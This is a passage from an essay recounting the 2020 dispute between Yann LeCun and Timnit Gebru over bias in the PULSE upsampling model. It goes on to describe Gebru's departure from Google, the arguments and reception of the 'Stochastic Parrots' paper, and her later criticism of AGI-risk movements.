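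Charles Isbell, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, worried that engineers who believe bias is in the data have less reason to examine their own assumptions. He also noted that when a network learns its own features, the only way left to give it knowledge about the world is to find perfect data. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, collected these replies in The Gradient.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi claimed that even a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error. El Mhamdi wrote that more people might look Black if the system minimised absolute error instead.

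To check this on a toy case, suppose that 70% of the values in a population are 0 and 30% are 1, and that a program must always give the same answer, c. Its average squared error is 0.7c² + 0.3(1 − c)², which is smallest at c = 0.3. Its average absolute error is 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c), or 0.3 + 0.4c, which is smallest at c = 0. So the choice of loss does change the answer, as El Mhamdi said, but in the opposite direction. Squared error gives a blend that partly reflects the minority, while absolute error ignores the minority. Real images are far more complicated, and the example has little bearing on PULSE, which picks one complete face instead of blending the possibilities.

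The search was a more plausible cause. Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, got more varied faces from the same blurry Obama and the same StyleGAN model by starting the search in different places. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 202*, quoted his conclusion that StyleGAN could produce diverse faces and that PULSE's algorithm "fails to capture that diversity". But Klingemann's program did not use exactly the same components, and the Duke team reported that new starting points had not helped.

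Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) later tested the question properly in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* by running PULSE on cats and dogs. With a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats, and inputs of 8 × 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. When they trained the generator on 80% cats, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats. This closely matches what LeCun had predicted with his Senegal example.

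But the same experiment suggests that data is not the whole explanation. In the first test, cats were 20% of the inputs but only about 5% of PULSE's outputs. Jalal and colleagues explain how a method can increase an imbalance. If 80% of animals are dogs, and a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce a given blurry picture, then the probability that the picture shows a dog is at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A program that always picks the more likely animal will therefore never return a cat.

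The alternative they tested, posterior sampling, picks an answer at random, weighted by probability, so in this example it would return a cat up to a third of the time. On the same pictures it produced about 18% cats, close to the true share. It still got 56% of the cats wrong, compared with 12% of the dogs, so even an algorithm that doesn't amplify the imbalance makes more mistakes on the minority.

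In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of LeCun's claim that used human faces. They trained PULSE and four other methods on a set of faces that was more than 80% white, and again on a racially balanced set. Balanced data made all five fairer. The share of faces that came out as a different race fell from 68% to 36% for DDRM, a diffusion model, but only from 65% to 59% for PULSE.

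The team also gave PULSE images too blurry to show race. When it had been trained on mostly white faces, almost all the faces it generated were white. After training on balanced data, it generated no white faces, and nearly all were Southeast Asian or Latino, according to the software that classified them. The classifier makes mistakes, and the balanced set was about four times larger, so some of the improvement may be due to having more data. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that correcting the training data would have fixed PULSE.

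The settings used to generate images also affect their racial mix. Maluleke and colleagues, who included Devin Guillory, one of LeCun's critics on Twitter, found that a later version of StyleGAN reproduced the racial mix of its training photographs. When they applied truncation, a common technique that reduces variety to make pictures look better, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to zero.

LeCun was therefore right that the data mattered a great deal, but wrong to suggest that the choice of method mattered so little. Even if he had been entirely right about PULSE, he would not have answered Gebru, who was talking about harms, some of which better training data would not prevent. Andrew Ng, a well-known teacher of machine learning, gave an example in *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*. Interest rates on payday loans can reach 459% in California, and a program that set them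 even-handedly would still hurt Black Americans most, because lenders target poor people and Black Americans use such loans disproportionately. Fabian Offert, in Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, thought that nobody outside films and games needed a tool like PULSE, and that police would use it despite any disclaimers.

### The argument over conduct

People also argued about how LeCun had treated Gebru. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, criticized him most sharply, saying he had answered an expert with a "17-tweet lecture which asked her not one question" and finished by telling a Black woman to control her emotions. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google, told LeCun "I know you mean well", but said that asking people to be less emotional is a way of preserving the balance of power. VentureBeat took Gebru's side and added that a 2019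 analysis had found no Black employees at the laboratory LeCun founded.

LeCun replied that the thread was "obviously not just for Timnit" but for readers who knew less than she did, and that he often learned from less experienced people. The best defence of his position came from the anonymous user he had endorsed, anon_tech_ML, who argued that the norms of the social justice movement were "eroding the ability for people to actually debate ideas". Le Roux had advised LeCun to resist defending himself even against unfounded criticism. That may help keep the peace, but if everyone did it, it would be hard to find out which criticisms were right.

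LeCun answered one of Gebru's points by explaining that he had not meant data was the only cause. But he showed no sign of having watched the tutorial, and much of the thread explained basics that she clearly knew. Gebru's tweets referred him to other work without saying what besides the data had gone wrong in PULSE, so people who had read only the tweets could not judge her case. LeCun could have been both condescending and arguing in good faith, which is roughly what Le Roux thought.

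Hardly anyone brought up long-term AI risk. The "dangers" in Wyble's tweet were the dangers of bias, and none of the tweets Kurenkov collected mentions AGI. The closest reference to long-term risk was LeCun's remark to The Verge that he had helped set up several groups concerned with AI fairness and safety.

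## Timnit Gebru's exit from Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Five months after the argument with LeCun, Gebru left Google during a conflict over a paper about large language models. She had written it with Emily Bender, the linguist who had criticised GPT-3 in July, and several others. Gebru says Google fired her on 2 December 2020, while Google says she resigned.

### What the paper argued

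Bender, Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in March 2021 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They asked whether language models could be too big. In two years the largest had grown about 4,600-fold, from 340 million parameters in Google's BERT to 1.57 trillion in its Switch-C. The paper described four problems with this growth.

One concern raised in "Stochastic Parrots" was the energy used to train language models. Bender and colleagues quoted a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell's team that training one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That training included a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs for the network. An ordinary training run of BERT's smaller version used about as much energy as a flight across the United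 States. Strubell's team also estimated that using such a search to raise a standard translation score by 0.1 points cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to suffer the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building similar ones in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

"Stochastic Parrots" also argued that even a huge collection of web text underrepresents some groups, because they drop out at each stage of collecting it. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. OpenAI then filtered the web text for GPT-3 by keeping pages that resembled GPT-2's training data. The web collection used for Switch-C left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about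 sex. This removes pornography, but also pages where gay and transgender people write about themselves. Because retraining is expensive, a model may also keep repeating attitudes that society has since given up. Nobody can check hundreds of gigabytes of text after collecting it, so the paper recommended collecting only as much as a team has the resources to document.

Their third concern was wasted research. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading language conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and many researchers were testing how well such models understood language. But other researchers had shown, by removing accidental clues from the questions, that the models often passed by exploiting those clues. Bender and colleagues thought this effort had taken time away from methods that deal with meaning, and from languages with little text online.

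The last concern gave the paper its title. People who read fluent text automatically imagine a writer who means something by it. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model has no such intention and only strings words together based on how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning", so they called it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The danger is that people will trust the text anyway. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Other researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and extremists could use such text to fill a recruitment forum with imaginary supporters.

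Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh the environmental and financial costs before starting a project, and to consult the people it might hurt. They recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They acknowledged that larger models had helped with speech recognition, which deaf people use for captions. They also asked whether developers could watermark generated text so that others could detect it.

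### The review and the exit

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* gives both sides' accounts of what happened at Google, in an email by Gebru and another by Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. In two months, she wrote, the policy staff had only asked her for updates. In November, her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the 27th. The criticisms were in a confidential document that her own manager could only read aloud to her. She wrote that she replied in detail and that the only answer was another order to retract.

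Google would also have accepted removing its employees' names from the paper, according to Wikipedia's *Stochastic parrot* article. On 30 November, without mentioning her own case, Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on legal protection for AI ethics researchers, similar to whistleblower protection.

She then sent Google a list of conditions. According to Dean, they included the names of everyone he and Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, had consulted about the paper, and their exact feedback. If Google refused, she would leave and work out an end date. In the same week she wrote to an internal mailing list, Google Brain Women and Allies, and told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She said only about 14% of the organisation's hires that year had been women and its leaders faced no consequences. She suggested looking for ways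 to put pressure on Google from outside. Dean later told staff that she had urged them to stop work on diversity programmes. This was a loose summary, because her email told them to try a different approach.

On 2 December, while Gebru was on holiday, Kacholia refused the conditions and accepted what she called Gebru's resignation. Kacholia added that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", because parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Google cut off Gebru's access to her account. That evening Gebru tweeted that Google had "immediately fired" her for the message. In tweets that night and the next day, she said she had not resigned and had meant to discuss her last day when she got back.

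Dean emailed his staff on the morning of 3 December. He wrote that the paper had reached Google's reviewers only a day before its deadline, although they needed two weeks, and that it was submitted without waiting for their feedback. He said the reviewers had decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored relevant research. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," he wrote.

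The two sides agree on most of these events. Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them, so it had some basis for calling this a resignation. But she had not yet set a date. Google chose one for her and explained the hurry by citing something she had written to colleagues, which looks more like a dismissal. Gebru still says on her Mastodon profile that Google fired her for writing about language models and for drawing attention to discrimination.

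They also disagree about the review. Both could be right about the timing, since telling a policy team that a paper is coming is different from handing it in. Dean concedes in his email that someone at Google approved the submission. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* quotes a tweet by Nicolas Le Roux, the Google researcher who had given LeCun advice in June. Le Roux said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

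### Twitter and the open letter

Twitter users read Gebru's version the night before Dean gave his, and Dean told his staff he was writing partly because of "speculation and misunderstanding on social media". Members of her team contradicted him publicly. Alex Hanna tweeted that it was "incredibly wild" to hear that your boss has resigned "when your boss hasn't resigned", and Mark Díaz called the email's diplomatic language "disgusting". Few readers could have known that Díaz had co-written the paper. The published version lists four authors, one of them under the name Shmargaret Shmitchell, and notes that some of the original seven had to take their names off. Bender (2021), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a later talk, identified Shmitchell as Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, and the missing three as Díaz, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Ben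 Hutchinson.

Gebru's account was easy to believe at the time. Fortune (2020) reported that the US labour board was accusing Google of using "terminations and intimidation" to suppress activism among its employees.

Her supporters also circulated an open letter telling Dean and the other managers to explain the review to the Ethical AI team and the public, and demanding a commitment to academic freedom. Reported signature counts differ because people kept signing and some counts cover only Google employees. An early count in DatacenterDynamics was 415 employees and 521 others. By mid-morning in California on 4 December, the letter had over 1,400 signatures, nearly 600 of them from Google, according to Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. An MIT Technology Review article updated on 7 December gives 1,400 for employees alone, plus 1,900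 other supporters. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, reported more than 5,300 signatures on 9 December, over 2,200 of them from Google.

That day Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff an investigation and said he would work to restore their trust. His memo apologised for the doubts that Gebru's departure had raised but not for how Google had treated her, and she rejected it on Twitter. Later in December Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics" that year, and in at least three cases had asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light.

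In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account after she reportedly used a program to search her emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February, saying she had copied confidential files and other employees' private data out of its systems. On the same day Dean announced the results of the investigation into Gebru's exit, though Google did not publish its findings. He promised new procedures for sensitive departures, a clearer process for approving papers, and performance reviews that would hold senior managers to diversity goals. Samy Bengio, Gebru's former manager, resigned in April. *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry* describes a crisis that lasted months and increased distrust of Google's research.

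### Whether the criticisms of the paper hold up

Dean said the paper had ignored research, including work on making large models more efficient and work on reducing their bias. The draft that MIT Technology Review read had 128 references. It mentioned some attempts to shrink models and measure their bias, but argued that these were not enough. Bender said she was "very open" to adding more references, and the published version has 158. A reviewer can reasonably ask for missing references, but that is normally a reason to revise a paper before publication, and the conference had its own reviewers.

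Dean had a strong case on energy. In April 2021 he and other researchers from Google and Berkeley calculated that the architecture search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes, roughly 88 times less than Strubell's estimate. Strubell's team had not had access to Google's hardware or to the details of the search. But the same researchers estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice Strubell's estimate for the search. "Stochastic Parrots" had therefore chosen a bad example, but theեmissions it warned about were real.

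Google also had a commercial reason to dislike the paper, since its search engine used BERT. Kahn pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had discussed bias and energy use, even though GPT-3 was OpenAI's only commercial product. This suggests that a company selling language models could tolerate such criticism. Nobody has shown that commercial motives decided the matter.

The most substantial public criticism came from Yoav Goldberg, who had disagreed with LeCun in June. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of the paper but said it was wrong to focus on model size. He argued that small models can also learn from bad data, produce biased text and waste energy, and that Switch-C had far more parameters than some models that required more computing. He feared that people would conclude small models were safe. Gebru replied on social media that "size" in the paper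 also meant the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that the paper showed that large datasets are not necessarily good, but did not show that their size is harmful.

Goldberg was right that the paper never specifies what size of model is too big, but he overstated his case when he wrote that "not a single criticism" in it was about model size. "Stochastic Parrots" cites a study in which larger models were more likely to reveal personal information from their training data. Documenting a dataset also takes more work as the dataset grows.

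Goldberg's other complaint was political. He thought "Stochastic Parrots" assumed that a model should reflect the world as its authors wanted it to be, when a model of language as people really use it has good uses too. For example, a program that has never seen a slur can't recognise one in a message it is supposed to block. Several readers objected that the paper lists possible harms and doesn't tell anyone to ban words from models. Bender replied on Twitter that web text is not a fair sample of how people use language. Goldberg added a note accepting that one could read the section as advice, in which case much of his disagreement disappeared.

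### The claim about meaning

The paper's claim that language models have no access to meaning has had more influence, and more critics, than the rest of the paper. Bender made a stronger version of the claim in a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers.

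Taken literally, this was already wrong in 2020. GPT-3 got most of the TriviaQA questions right, and random guessing would get almost none. The theorems that language models have since proved are even harder to explain by chance. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each step right, it would get a 200-step proof right less than once in a billion attempts.

A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Training a model to predict text rewards likely words whether or not they are true, so any truth in the output is a side effect. That was a fair description of GPT-3. But developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers and reward the correct ones, so the description no longer fits the best models.

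In a footnote, Bender and colleagues also suggest judging whether a system has communicative intent by asking whether it, or the organisation using it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. No test score could refute this part of their claim, because a model could prove any number of theorems without meeting that criterion. Accountability matters a great deal if a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice. But if "meaning" requires accountability, we can't infer anything about what a model can do from its lack of meaning. A column in Communications of the ACM that cited the phrase inferred that choosing one word at a time made new ideas unlikely, and the new proofs count against that.

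People who argue about stochastic parrots often mean different claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post from the rationalist side, separates several of them and complains that critics of language models keep using the phrase after others have refuted the claim at issue. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, accepts many of the ethical concerns in "Stochastic Parrots" but considers its claims about meaning either irrelevant or "completely wrong".

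Bender has maintained her position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term covers unrelated technologies, and that calling them all AI creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. She writes that the programs that fold proteins, play chess, translate and produce text are "all separate systems". Specialised chess and protein programs are indeed separate, but GPT-3 translated and answered questions with a single network.

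### Gebru and the people worried about AGI

There is little record of what people worried about AGI said about Gebru's exit in December 2020. The articles by Kahn, MIT Technology Review and Platformer quote none of them. "Stochastic Parrots" thanks Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, and Iason Gabriel of DeepMind for comments and discussion. So some people at two companies trying to build AGI knew about the work, but the acknowledgments don't record what they thought of it.

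Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after leaving Google. The interview *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026) describes DAIR as an independent organisation whose research is rooted in communities. In it, Gebru calls the AI field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and says research money should not come from companies or the military.

She also became a leading critic of effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Many supporters of both want to prevent an AI catastrophe. In a November 2022 essay in Wired, Gebru argued that their money had helped to fund the race towards AGI in the name of safety. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped the two with rationalism, transhumanism and three other movements under the acronym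 TESCREAL, and traced their ideas back to eugenics. They recommended building systems with a defined purpose, arguing that engineers can't test the safety of a machine meant to do everything.

Her position has hardened as the models have improved. In October 2026, after she won a Right Livelihood Award, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quoted her as saying that executives advertise "superintelligent" systems instead of discussing unreliable ones, and lobby to regulate themselves. In Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she said she had asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, and he had replied that AI could kill every human and climate change would not. Gebru interprets such warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't.

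Executives may well benefit from such warnings, but the warnings could still be true. Gebru's argument that executives should answer for faulty products under existing law doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the effective altruist and rationalist communities, replied in the magazine Asterisk in 2024 that the TESCREAL label treats people who disagree with one another as a single movement. The 2023 open letter that Gebru mentioned to Duran is an example, since it asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models.
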